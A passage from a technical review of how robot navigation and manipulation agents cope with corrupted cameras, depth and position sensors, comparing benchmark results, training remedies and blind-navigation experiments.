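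Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend that anyone using the RobustNav benchmark keep its corruptions out of training, so that agents first encounter them in the test. This allows a fair comparison of how well agents handle unfamiliar corruptions, but the score can't measure how well an agent could perform with a damaged camera after training with one.

### Agents from the Habitat Challenge

The PointNav agents in RobustNav had a position sensor that always worked. The Habitat Challenge, an annual navigation contest, made the task harder by removing this sensor and adding noise to the cameras and the robot's movements. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao et al., 2021) reports that agents with a 99.6% success rate in the easier setting succeeded only 0.3% of the time in the harder one. Adding visual odometry, which estimates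 a robot's movement by comparing successive images, raised success in the harder setting to 71.7%. The remaining sensors therefore allowed a much higher success rate than 0.3%.

Colour images matter more when an agent has to work out its own position. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a version of the 2020 contest winner that used both colour and depth. Spatter on the colour camera did no harm when there was no other noise, with success at 92.5% for clean images and 94.8% for spatter. Under contest conditions, replacing the usual image noise with spatter cut success from 65.9% to 41.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different checkpoints, but it suggests that how well a depth sensor protects an agent against degraded colour images depends on what else the agent needs its colour camera for.

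Rajič (2022), in *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents*, tested two entries from the Habitat Challenge (2021). UCU MLab had come second on the leaderboard with a success rate of 95%, and VO2021, which used Zhao and colleagues' code, had come third with 81%. Rajič ran both in 42 configurations, of which 17 had only visual corruptions, 5 had only changes to the robot's movement, and 20 had both.

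VO2021, the lower-ranked agent, was more robust and coped reasonably well with low light, motion blur, defocus and speckle noise. UCU MLab failed under moderate and severe speckle noise, where even a simple baseline did better. Rajič attributes VO2021's robustness to the design of its visual odometry, which its developers built to be robust. But the two agents differ in many ways, so the test can't show whether the design or the training that came with it made VO2021 more robust.

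Both agents failed under random colour changes, a narrower view, random shifts of the image and doubled movement noise. Changing the colours leaves most walls and furniture visible, so unfamiliarity is the more likely cause of that failure. Random shifts may be a more fundamental problem, because an agent that infers its movement by comparing two images can mistake a shift for its own movement.

### NavTrust and the use of depth

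In *NavTrust*, a more recent study of this kind, Jiang and colleagues tested seven agents. Three follow spoken-style instructions (NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav) and four search for objects (WMNav, L3MVN, PSL and VLFM). They corrupted the colour image in eight ways: motion blur, low light with and without sensor noise, spatter, lens flare, defocus, a black disc in the centre of the image, and intermittent black frames. They corrupted the depth readings in four ways: random noise, missing readings, false echoes from corners and shiny surfaces (multipath), and coarse rounding. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, they used 0.5 for object search and one set of instructions, and 0.6 for the other set.

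Defocus, flare and spatter lowered success rates by only 6 or 7 percentage points on average. Intermittent black frames lowered them more, mainly for agents that rely on colour images alone. NaVid lost 22 points, Uni-NaVid 25 and PSL 27. Of the agents that also use depth, ETPNav lost 15 points and L3MVN lost none. VLFM was the most robust to colour corruption, keeping on average 94% of the success rate it had with uncorrupted images, compared with 64% for Uni-NaVid and 62% for NaVid.

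Corrupting the depth sensor produced a very different ranking. The table gives the success rates of three object-search agents.

| Agent | Clean | Random depth noise | Multipath | Coarse rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% | 51% |
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% | 51% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% | 49% |

Damaged colour images had barely affected VLFM, but it failed completely when its depth readings were noisy. Jiang and colleagues explain that noisy readings distort the map such an agent uses to plan its route. WMNav makes its decisions from a colour panorama and uses depth only to place things in space, so depth errors affect it less.

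ETPNav, the instruction follower, depends heavily on its depth sensor because it chooses the points it walks to from depth alone. Random noise lowered its success rate only from 56% to 53%, but missing readings lowered it to 37%. Averaged over the four depth corruptions, ETPNav and WMNav both kept 87% of their clean success rate, but ETPNav kept less of its SPL (79% against 86%), so its routes became less direct. A depth sensor can therefore help an agent cope with a camera failure, but it also adds another sensor that can fail.

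WMNav's 49% also helps explain VLFM's collapse. Both agents searched for objects with colour and depth, and WMNav did almost as well with noisy depth as with clean. The noise evidently left enough information for the task, at least for a robot that takes in a full panorama, so VLFM's zero probably reflects how it processes its readings. More exposure to noise might not fix this, because several of the agents are training-free, as Jiang and colleagues mention when explaining why they tried their remedies for damaged images and depth only on ETPNav. If an agent builds its map with hand-written rules, the fix would be to change those rules.

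### Robot arms

Most sensor-degradation tests for manipulation build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that current models nearly always complete. The six open models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged between 96.5% and 98.1% on clean input, so those scores barely distinguish them.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei and colleagues applied seven kinds of change to ten models, including one called sensor noise, which covers blur and similar image damage. Sensor noise cut UniVLA's success from 95.2% to 25.3%, but π0's only from 94.2% to 79.4%. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) points out that the default setting corrupts only the external camera, so a model that also has a camera on the robot's wrist keeps one clean view. OpenVLA-OFT scored 76.7% under noise with a wrist camera, and a version without one scored 51.4%. Some of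 the apparent tolerance of noise therefore comes from having a second, undamaged sensor.

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels according to how often four existing models succeeded. A level-5 rating means that those models often failed, which doesn't necessarily mean that the image contains less information. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied conditions, its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so most of its earlier failures with moved cameras were due to training.

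*LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026) covers more of the robot's inputs. Chen and colleagues tested seven VLAs under 22 perturbations. Ten of these affect vision, three affect proprioception, and the rest affect the instruction, the robot's actions or the scene. Each perturbation has three severity levels, and each model made 200 unperturbed attempts and 13,200 perturbed ones.

Some models ranked differently on clean and perturbed tests. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95% of clean attempts and CogACT in 94%, but across all perturbations CogACT led by 58.3% to 49.7%. The clean difference was only two attempts out of 200, effectively a tie. About three points of CogACT's 8.7-point lead come from a single perturbation unrelated to the sensors, in which the experimenters added distracting clauses to the instruction and AVA-VLA almost always failed. CogACT still led on the 13 perturbations of vision and proprioception,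 averaging about 57% to AVA-VLA's average of about 49%.

The next table gives success rates for five of the models. The noise is at its mildest setting, with random errors of about 1% of the pixel range, and the other three faults are at their strongest.

| Model | Clean | Faint image noise | Strong defocus | 40% of image covered | No proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 74% | 0% | 21.5% | 70.5% |
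| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% | 19% | 0.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95% | 66% | 47% | 20.5% | 64.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 64.5% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| UniVLA | 79% | 57% | 1% | 8% | 55% |

Every model lost more than 20 points in the column for faint noise, which is odd because noise this weak removes almost nothing from an image. π0.5 also scored between 73% and 76% under the mildest settings of several unrelated perturbations, including high-quality JPEG compression, slight changes in brightness, small errors in joint readings and small errors in executing its movements. The last of these doesn't affect the camera. Stranger still, π0.5 did better with five stray objects on the table (93%) than with one (75.5%).

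Losses this similar across such different faults suggest that some other difference between the clean and perturbed runs contributed to the drop. If so, the benchmark overstates the damage from its mildest faults. Comparisons between severity levels are more reliable, because an effect common to all perturbed runs would largely cancel. They show that defocus harmed π0.5, whose success fell from 72.5% at the mildest setting to 27% and then to zero.

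### Where the retention score misleads

Both NavTrust and LIBERO-MOR combine retention under many corruptions into a single score. If m₀ is an agent's success rate on clean input and mₖ its success rate under corruption k, the average over K corruptions is

retention = (1/K) × Σ mₖ / m₀

Chen and colleagues instead divide the average perturbed success rate by the clean success rate. This gives the same result when every corruption has equal weight, because the denominator is the same for each one.

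An average across corruptions can hide near-total failure under one of them. L3MVN's success rate was 50% on clean input. Under NavTrust's four depth corruptions, it was 51% with coarse rounding, 2% with random noise, and 25% and 34% with the other two. Its average retention was therefore 0.56, or just over half its clean success rate.

Agents that rarely succeed get misleading scores for a different reason. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of clean attempts, mostly when it starts so close to the goal that it hardly needs to see. Covering its camera might lower success to 8%. Its retention is then 0.8, compared with 0.67 for an agent that falls from 90% to 60%, although the second agent remains far more useful. With so few successes, one or two lucky attempts can also change the ratio considerably.

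A high score may also mean that the agent hardly used the sensor. Fei and colleagues found a clear case with language, where OpenVLA-OFT seemed robust to reworded instructions because it was ignoring them. Its success on one group of tasks barely changed when they gave it blank instructions. When they named a different object in the instruction, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task anyway.

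*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six models while hiding the target object in the camera images. π0.5's success rate fell only from 97.2% to 93.4%. But when the experimenters moved the target and put another object in its usual place, success fell to 22%, and the models often reached for the wrong object. They had apparently learned where the target normally stands. *LIBERO-VPro* therefore warns that high success with hidden objects may reflect learned habits as much as robustness. Such shortcuts are common in LIBERO. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a small network that could not read the instruction came close to the best reported scores.

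Removing a sensor's readings is not enough to tell whether an agent ignores that sensor. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 scored 70.5% with all its proprioceptive readings set to zero, about the same as when only a tenth of them were out of date. But large errors in the reported position of the gripper cut its success to 31%, so the readings do influence it, and false readings did more harm than none. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) builds this kind of check into the benchmark by separating the sensors that are useful for each task from those that are not. Losing a useless sensor should not harm an agent's performance, but if losing a useful one doesn't either, the agent was probably relying on something else.

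### Three explanations for one result

π0.5's results with a partly covered camera show why a drop in a finished agent's performance doesn't identify its own cause. As a random shape covered 10%, 20% and then 40% of the image, its success fell from 97% to 62%, 45% and 21.5%.

π0.5's unfamiliarity with the shapes would produce this decline. Chen and colleagues added the shapes only during testing, and a larger shape makes the image less like the images the model was trained on. If it were also trained on images with these shapes, it might learn to ignore them and use the rest of the image.

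Lost information would also produce this result. A larger shape is more likely to hide the object or the gripper. If the robot can't locate them from its other readings, it can only guess, and practice would help very little.

A weak model would also do worse as the shape covering part of the image grew, even if it had practised with covered images and the remaining clues were enough to locate the hidden object. The object may have been visible a moment earlier, or its position may follow from the other things in view, but the network may be unable to remember or combine such clues. It would then need a better architecture or more capacity to learn.

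Covering the image with random shapes was the most damaging perturbation in LIBERO-MOR on average, and it hurt all seven models badly. This doesn't show whether the cause was their training or a lack of visible information, because developers had trained or adapted all of them on the same kind of clean demonstrations, and the shapes were probably unfamiliar to every one. In LIBERO-VPro, hiding the gripper or the points of contact harmed π0.5 far more than hiding the target. That makes it plausible that the random shapes did their damage by covering the gripper, but it doesn't show whether a model with suitable training could have succeeded without seeing the gripper.

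Another agent's success can rule out lost information as the main cause of a failure. TBD-VLA's success does so for motion blur, and also for strong defocus if the models received the same camera views. But low scores don't show that the information was missing, even if every agent tested scores low. None of the five models in the table scored above 21.5% on the covered images, and all three explanations remain open for that test.

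### Finding failures and ranking agents

Someone about to deploy a particular robot may care more about whether it fails than why. They would want to know that VLFM collapses under depth noise before the robot enters a building, whether the remedy is retraining, new mapping rules or a better sensor. Tests on trained agents find such failures with little work, because they require no further training and can cover dozens of faults.

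These tests can also reveal failures that depend on the task. In LIBERO-VPro's trials on a real robot arm, the experimenters delayed the external camera by a single planning cycle. When the task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, π0.5 succeeded in all ten attempts without the delay and in two of ten with it. On a simpler task, moving an object from one side to the other, it still succeeded in all ten attempts with the delay. These rates are rough because there were only ten attempts per condition, but the drop on the first task is too large to be due to chance.

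The same tests can rank agents as their developers supply them, if the mix of faults resembles the conditions of use. LIBERO-MOR weights its 22 perturbations equally, which puts π0.5 first with 62.7%, against 59.5% for TBD-VLA. On the ten visual perturbations alone, TBD-VLA leads by 60.9% to 56.2% because it handled blur and shaking or shifting cameras better, although π0.5 did better when splashes or random shapes covered part of the image. TBD-VLA would therefore be the better choice where the camera often shakes or loses focus, but not where the lens gets dirty. It would also be a poor choice for a robot that might lose proprioception, since it almost never succeeded without it.

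## Experiments that vary the agent's training

Separating the exposure gap from the residual gap requires R(d,d), the success of an agent trained and tested on degraded input. Researchers obtain it by training several copies of an agent, each on a different amount of degradation, and testing each copy at several levels. The results form a grid of training conditions against test conditions.

### Lidar noise and camera blackouts in a maze

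Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, built such a grid for a simulated robot in a 10-by-10-metre maze. The robot had 50 steps to reach a goal without hitting anything. It sensed the maze with either a camera or a lidar, which measures distances by laser and here gave 20 readings across a half-circle. In each attempt, the simulator placed a square zone of interference at random. Inside the zone, the lidar readings had random errors of up to 5 metres, or the camera image went black. The zones were 3, 5 or 7 metres wide, so the largest could cover almost half the floor.

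The researchers compared four reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. PPO and TD3 have no memory of earlier images. PPO-LSTM adds a memory to PPO. DreamerV3 also has a memory, and it learns a model of how its surroundings change. The lidar comparison included only PPO and TD3, because PPO-LSTM never learned the task from lidar and DreamerV3 had no advantage there. The table gives their success rates at the two ends of the test range.

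| Algorithm | Noise zone in training | Tested without noise | Tested with a 7-metre zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 83.0% | 35.2% |
| PPO | 3 metres | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| TD3 | None | 87.2% | 51.4% |
| TD3 | 3 metres | 69.6% | Below 51.4% |

Training with noise helped PPO. The PPO agents trained with 3-, 5- and 7-metre noise zones all did worse than the one trained without noise when the test maze had no noise, but they did better than it once the test zone reached 5 metres. Training with noise generally did not help TD3, and the TD3 agent trained without noise did best at every test zone size.

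TD3's exposure gap was therefore negative, which neither unfamiliar input nor missing information can explain. An agent that trains with noise could in principle learn the same policy as the clean-trained agent. If it learns a worse one, its training has failed to find the best policy available, and R(d,d) underestimates the return that the sensor allows.

With PPO, noisy training increased crashes as well as successes. In one set of 100 attempts with 7-metre zones, the clean-trained robot reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time 50 times. The robot trained with 3-metre zones reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times. It had learned to keep driving when its readings made no sense. The reward encouraged this because it penalised running out of time as much as crashing. Anyone who prefers a stationary robot to a damaged one could reasonably regard the noisy training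 as harmful.

The camera tests allow a full division of the drop for DreamerV3 and TD3 with 3-metre blackout zones.

| Algorithm | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, blackout test | Blackout training, blackout test | Exposure gap | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 73.2% | 80.6% | 7.4 points | 10.2 points |
| TD3 | 88.8% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 4.8 points | 15.6 points |

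DreamerV3 generally did best with the camera, even though its images were only 64 by 64 pixels and the others' were at least 150 pixels wide. Some of TD3's residual gap must therefore come from the algorithm. Memory alone doesn't explain DreamerV3's lead, since PPO-LSTM also has memory and reached only 58.6% after blackout training, the lowest of the four. These differences are uncertain, because Wisniewski and colleagues repeated the tests five times but don't describe repeating the training. The standard error of DreamerV3's 73.2% was 6.8 points, almost as large as its exposure gap.

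A further test removed the obstacles and placed the blackout zone around the goal, which was always in the centre of the maze in the camera experiments. The clean-trained PPO robot tended to stop as soon as the image went black, and its successes fell from 100 in 100 attempts to 5. After training with blackouts, it drove in circles in the dark and reached the goal 75 times. The exposure gap is 70 points, even though a black image contains no information. The robot had learned to search blindly, a simple form of learned compensation, so a large exposure gap does not prove that the degraded images were informative.

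PPO robots trained with larger blackout zones, of 5 or 7 metres, could not reliably find the goal even with a working camera and no obstacles, because they had seen too little during training to learn basic navigation. Someone who tested them only in blackouts might have blamed the camera instead of their training.

### When practice with noise made agents worse

Rosano, Furnari and colleagues (2020), in *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat*, had already found that exposure could help in one setting and hurt in a similar one. Their agent performed point-goal navigation in a model of a 150-square-metre office, and had to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal to succeed. The degraded sensor was its position sensor, not its camera.

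The agent succeeded in 99.1% of attempts with computer-rendered images and perfect position readings. The next table breaks down the drop in success rate as the position sensor got worse.

| Typical position error | Trained without noise | Trained with the same noise | Exposure gap | Residual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 metres and 7° | 89.1% | 93.8% | 4.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.4 metres and 15° | 56.6% | 79.1% | 22.5 points | 20.0 points |
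| 0.8 metres and 30° | 18.7% | 41.3% | 22.6 points | 57.8 points |

Practice recovered about half of the loss at the two lower noise levels, but only 28% at the highest. This would be expected if large errors destroy information the task needs, since an agent whose position reading is off by 80 centimetres will struggle to stop within 20 centimetres of anything. But the network had a memory, so with longer training it might have learned to average more readings.

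The result reversed when the researchers replaced the rendered images with photographs of the real office and added noise to the agent's movements. An agent trained without noise had an SPL, a measure that combines success with the directness of the route, of 0.80 when tested without noise. Its SPL fell to 0.66, 0.40 and 0.15 at the three noise levels. Agents trained with the matching noise scored lower, at 0.47, 0.31 and 0.08.

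Rosano and colleagues suggest that navigating from real images was a harder task. The training budget may have mattered too. Both kinds of agent had 1.2 million frames to adapt from rendered images to photographs, but the noise-trained agents also had to learn to handle noise in that time. As with TD3, the noise-trained agents' scores cannot represent the limit of the sensor, because a better policy for the same noisy input already existed.

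Noise can hinder learning even when an agent's sensors are perfect. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) trained agents on simplified versions of the arcade games PacMan, Pong and Breakout. They added noise to the games' dynamics, not to the sensors, so an action occasionally led to a situation that the normal rules would not allow. When tested in the noisy game, agents trained without noise outscored agents trained with it in many of the 60 variants. The name comes from an analogy with practising tennis indoors for a windy match.

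The advantage appeared mainly when both agents had explored similar situations during training. When their exploration differed more, the agent trained in the noisy game tended to do better. A plausible explanation is that noise makes it harder to learn which actions work, and this outweighs the benefit of realistic practice unless the noisy game contains situations the agent would otherwise never meet. Most of these agents were simple learners that store a value for every action in every situation, so the result may not carry over to robots with large neural networks.

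These experiments from 2020 to 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because they used short training runs and much smaller models than the VLAs that researchers have since tried to make robust. They do show that adding noise to an agent's training can make the agent worse for reasons unrelated to its sensors.

### Training current systems on corrupted data

The most direct remedy is still to train the agent on corrupted input, as developers of walking robots do with simulated depth images. Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on ETPNav, the instruction-following navigator that uses colour and depth. Data augmentation mixes corrupted images into the training data. Distillation trains a student agent on corrupted input to match the actions and internal features of a teacher agent already trained with augmentation. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into a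 network whose original weights stay fixed.

The table gives the resulting retention scores.

| Remedy | Colour corruptions | Depth corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new corruption in each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one corruption per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with stronger corruptions | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Keeping one corruption throughout an episode worked better than changing it in every frame, probably because ETPNav builds a map as it goes and constant changes disrupt the mapping. The adapters raised depth retention from 0.62 to 0.89 but failed on colour images. Jiang and colleagues attribute this failure to an incompatibility with the colour encoder.

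With the best remedy for each depth corruption, ETPNav's success rate was 59% with random noise, 66% with missing readings, 62% with false echoes and 63% with coarse rounding, compared with 65% for the original agent on clean inputs. Choosing the best remedies after seeing the results slightly inflates these rates, but the damaged readings, combined with intact colour images, evidently allowed almost normal performance. The augmentation results alone would have suggested that damaged depth readings reduced ETPNav's success by at least a quarter. For missing readings, one form of augmentation reached only 25% while distillation reached 66%, so the training method mattered far more than the sensor.

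Augmentation also helped on a real robot, where ETPNav needed 42 steps instead of 50 in noisy low light and 46 instead of 52 with intermittent black frames. The comparison included only kinds of corruption used in training, and it does not report the treated agents' success rates on clean input. Its high scores therefore show how well ETPNav handles faults it was trained on, but not whether that training made it worse on clean input.

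Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, developed a more selective method for robot arms. At each training step, the model learns from a clean image and also from a corrupted version, for which the correct action stays the same. Small worst-case errors in the images and actions make the training harder still. To choose which corruption to practise at step *n*, the method picks the one with the highest score:

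rᵢ + α × √(log n / nᵢ)

Here rᵢ is how much corruption *i* currently increases the model's error, nᵢ is how often the method has chosen that corruption, and α sets the weight of the second term. The method therefore mostly chooses the most harmful corruptions but keeps returning to those it has rarely chosen.

Guo and colleagues tested it on the simulated LIBERO tasks with π0, an earlier relative of π0.5. They also trained a version of π0 on randomly chosen corruptions. The table gives success rates under each of six camera faults.

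| Camera fault | Original π0 | Random corruptions in training | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Random noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 88.7% | 95.5% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| Rotated image | 73.3% | 85.9% | 94.4% |
| Shifted image | 74.6% | 72.3% | 92.7% |

The study's 17 disturbances also included changes to instructions, movements and surroundings. Across all 17, RobustVLA raised average success from 62.6% to 76.6%. Training with random corruption lowered it slightly, to 61.8%.

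In the row for dead pixels, the residual gap is 41.5 points with random corruption training and 2.2 points with RobustVLA. The camera fault is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the larger gap came from inadequate training rather than from essential information hidden by the dead pixels.

On a real arm, Guo and colleagues also found that additional clean demonstrations made π0 more robust. Its success rate on one task under disturbances rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65% with 100, while RobustVLA reached 92.5% with 25. Training on clean demonstrations can therefore provide some robustness to degraded input, although much less than deliberately training on such input.

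The study names only one disturbance that was absent from RobustVLA's training, an external push on the robot, and success under that disturbance rose from 37.1% to 40.8%. Because a push is not a sensor fault, the large gains in the table are not evidence that the model would cope with a new kind of camera damage.

### Separating practice with corruption from practice on the task

In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that clean and corrupted inputs conflict during training, because the model must attend to fine detail in the clean ones and ignore it in the corrupted ones. They therefore train the model first for 50,000 steps on increasingly severe corruptions of its instructions and images, and then for 8,000 steps on clean data at a tenth of the learning rate.

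The method helped much more with corrupted instructions than with corrupted images. It raised the average success rate of OpenVLA, an open model, from 47.0% to 51.3% on the visual corruptions used in training. Mixing clean and corrupted data in a single stage reached 51.1%, so separating the stages made almost no difference for vision. Some gains were much larger, such as π0's improvement from 52.5% to 88.75% with a shifted image.

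The first stage alone lowered OpenVLA's success on these familiar visual corruptions to 45.0%, below the original model's. Returning to clean data then raised it above the original's. This resembles the indoor-training effect, but with a large network and corrupted images. A model trained on corrupted data may still fail because it has become worse at the task itself, and training on clean data can repair that.

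The benefit of practice was also specific to the severity of the corruption. After STRONG-VLA training, OpenVLA succeeded in 65% of attempts with random noise at the benchmark's ordinary level. In a comparison with much stronger noise, it succeeded in 1%, while the RobustVLA version succeeded in 60.9%. STRONG-VLA training worked better for strong colour changes, where π0 succeeded in 93.3% of attempts, compared with 69.5% for RobustVLA. Most of RobustVLA's remaining loss under colour changes therefore did not come from the limits of the camera.

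Of the three studies of corrupted training data, only the one by Xie and colleagues kept some visual corruptions out of training. STRONG-VLA changed average success on these corruptions by +0.06 points for OpenVLA, −0.63 for OpenVLA-OFT and +1.44 for π0. But this was a weak test, because the original models had lost less than two points on them, which left little to recover, and because the corruptions were familiar types of noise that now varied from frame to frame. The results don't show whether the method helps with new kinds of camera damage.

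### The cost on clean input

In the maze experiments, training with 3-metre noise zones lowered PPO's performance in a clean maze with lidar by 15 points and TD3's by 17.6. With a camera, the losses ranged from 0.6 points for PPO to 9.8 for PPO-LSTM, and DreamerV3 lost 4.4. Al Makdah and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of trade-off for perception learned from limited data.

Recent methods sacrifice much less performance on clean input. RobustVLA lowered π0's score on clean input by half a point. STRONG-VLA lowered OpenVLA's by 1 point and OpenVLA-OFT's by 0.75, and raised π0's by 2.75. RobustVLA includes clean images in every training step and STRONG-VLA ends training with them, which probably protects normal performance. In Xie and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, successes on clean input fell from eight to six out of ten on one task and stayed at ten on another, but there were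 too few attempts to establish a loss.

The conflict between clean and corrupted images may also be milder in today's models than the theory suggests. Xie and colleagues compared the directions in which learning from clean and corrupted inputs would change OpenVLA's weights, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The measure was 0.51 for corrupted images, so learning from them would change the weights in partly the same direction as learning from clean ones. It was only 0.09 for corrupted instructions.

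The remaining gap is also easier to interpret when training with degraded sensors only slightly lowers the agent's performance with clean ones, because little of the gap can then come from a loss of general skill.

### Changing the architecture without new data

Other remedies leave the training data unchanged. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from VLA-Adapter, a small model with half a billion parameters, and looked for where image corruption did the most damage inside it. They traced much of the problem to the projector, which converts the vision network's output into a form the language model can use.

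The vision network describes each patch of an image by a list of numbers, one for each of its channels. A standard projector passes on all of this, including noise. The new component measures which channels vary together across the image, on the assumption that useful content appears in several related channels while noise doesn't. Its central operation is

Z = V × σ(τ × QᵀK)

where QᵀK measures how strongly each pair of channels varies together, τ is a learned scale, and σ converts the result into a gate between 0 and 1. The gates determine how much of the processed channels V reaches the output Z. Because such filtering can also remove fine detail that a gripper needs, a conventional projector runs alongside it and the model adds the two outputs.

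Fu and colleagues trained both models on the same clean demonstrations. The table compares the models' success on the four groups of LIBERO tasks, with clean images and at the strongest of five corruption levels.

| Task group | VLA-Adapter, clean | StableVLA, clean | VLA-Adapter, corrupted | StableVLA, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.0% | 96.2% | 58.5% | 82.0% |
| Object | 96.8% | 98.8% | 29.3% | 70.2% |
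| Goal | 97.4% | 98.0% | 47.3% | 71.9% |
| Long | 94.4% | 93.6% | 26.2% | 45.3% |

Average success on corrupted images rose from 40% to 67%, and success on clean images did not fall overall. Every corruption was new to both models, so this is a much stronger test of unfamiliar damage than those of RobustVLA and STRONG-VLA. The benefit was small on CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts chains of five tasks in an unfamiliar setting. Under the strongest corruption, the average number of completed tasks rose from 1.44 to 1.51.

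The training data did not change, so lack of exposure cannot have been the only cause of VLA-Adapter's failures on LIBERO. Its architecture, and hence its model ability, was also responsible. StableVLA gained 27 points with the same corrupted images, so at least that much of the average loss was not due to missing information.

The noise's unfamiliarity may still have hurt performance. The new projector may help because it passes less of the unfamiliar noise to the language model. Training VLA-Adapter on corrupted images might have recovered many of the same points, so the contributions of exposure and architecture can overlap and need not add up to the total drop.

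### Restoring the image before the policy uses it

Experiments can also leave the policy unchanged. The Corruption Restoration Transformer is a separate network trained to restore corrupted images before the policy receives them. It has no second view of the scene, so if the policy succeeds again, the corrupted image and what the network had learned about such scenes must together have been enough for the task.

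That inference depends heavily on what the restorer has learned. A network trained on thousands of images of the same table can fill in a hidden bowl where a bowl usually stands. This would restore the policy's success in familiar scenes, but it could send the gripper to the wrong place if someone had moved the bowl. A restorer therefore needs to be tested on unfamiliar layouts as well as unfamiliar corruptions.

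Guo and colleagues tested a related method, BYOVLA, on the unchanged π0 model. BYOVLA finds the parts of an image that the policy is too sensitive to and uses other large models to paint over irrelevant details. Its designers intended it for visual distractions, not for damaged sensors. It raised success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 43.1%, so at least 22 points of the loss from dead pixels could be recovered without retraining the policy. With random noise, it raised success by 7.3 points.

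BYOVLA improved performance by an average of only 4 points across the six camera faults, and it made colour changes and shifted images more harmful. It lowered performance on clean input by less than a point but took about 50 times as long to run as RobustVLA, roughly nine minutes per attempt instead of 11 seconds. RobustVLA, which retrains the policy, reached 93.8% with the same proportion of dead pixels, more than twice BYOVLA's rate, so BYOVLA's limited success doesn't show how much information the damaged images contained.

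## Agents trained without sight or with impaired sight

In most of the experiments that varied training, the agent had a usable sensor at least part of the time. Some researchers instead train agents with a missing or impaired sense throughout training. These agents have always had the impairment, so distribution shift can't explain their failures. The failures must come from missing information, a weak network, or training that did not find the best policy.

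### Blind agents that reach a known point

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained point-goal navigators that had no camera, depth sensor or sense of touch. At each step, the agent received the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It also received its distance from the goal once it was within half a metre. Both these readings and the agent's movements were free of error. The agent could step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. Its network was an LSTM, which keeps a running summary of earlier steps, and this memory was empty at the start of every attempt.

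The agents trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned indoor environments. Wijmans and colleagues then tested them on 1,008 routes in 18 environments that the agents had never visited. The routes were 1.2 to 30 metres long, and none was nearly straight. The agents stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1% of attempts.

| Navigator | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 0.63 |
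| Wall-following rule with perfect advice | 100% | 0.46 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 0.83 |

An agent using the wall-following rule heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall around to the other side. It took longer routes than the blind agent, even though the experimenters specified the better direction, left or right, each time it hit a wall.

The residual gap between the blind agent and the one with a depth camera was about zero in success and 0.20 in SPL. Sight made the routes shorter but did not make the agent more likely to arrive. The gap is approximate because the sighted agent came from an earlier study and had trained on more buildings.

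A blind agent's score on a task also sets a minimum for the perceptual capacity of an agent with a damaged camera and a perfect position sensor, because that agent could always ignore its camera. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' colour-camera agent had such a position sensor, yet it failed in about two-thirds of attempts with a spattered lens. The buildings and the size of the turns differed from those in the blind agent's test, but missing information is unlikely to explain most of those failures. The agent had probably learned to rely on its camera and could not ignore it.

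A blind agent's high score is weak evidence that it can navigate unfamiliar buildings if it was trained in the test building. When Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents in a single environment with fixed coordinates, the agents memorised the shortest routes and reached an SPL of 0.99 there, but they never succeeded in new environments.

### Collisions and memory

The blind agents spent most of their time close to walls, although their reward favoured speed. They had no collision sensor, but a forward step that covers less than the usual distance implies a collision. To test whether the agents' memory contained this information, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict from the memory whether the last action had caused a collision. The classifier was right 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still right 96% of the time when it used only 10 of the 3,072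 values in the memory.

These ten values are the "collision neurons". The agent had in effect learned to use its position sensor as a touch sensor, a clear case of learned compensation. Robots that walk without cameras compensate in a similar way. The classifier shows only that the memory contains information about collisions, but the agent would struggle to follow a wall blind without using that information.

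Wijmans and colleagues measured how far back the agent's memory reached by limiting that memory to the most recent observations. With only the current observation, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

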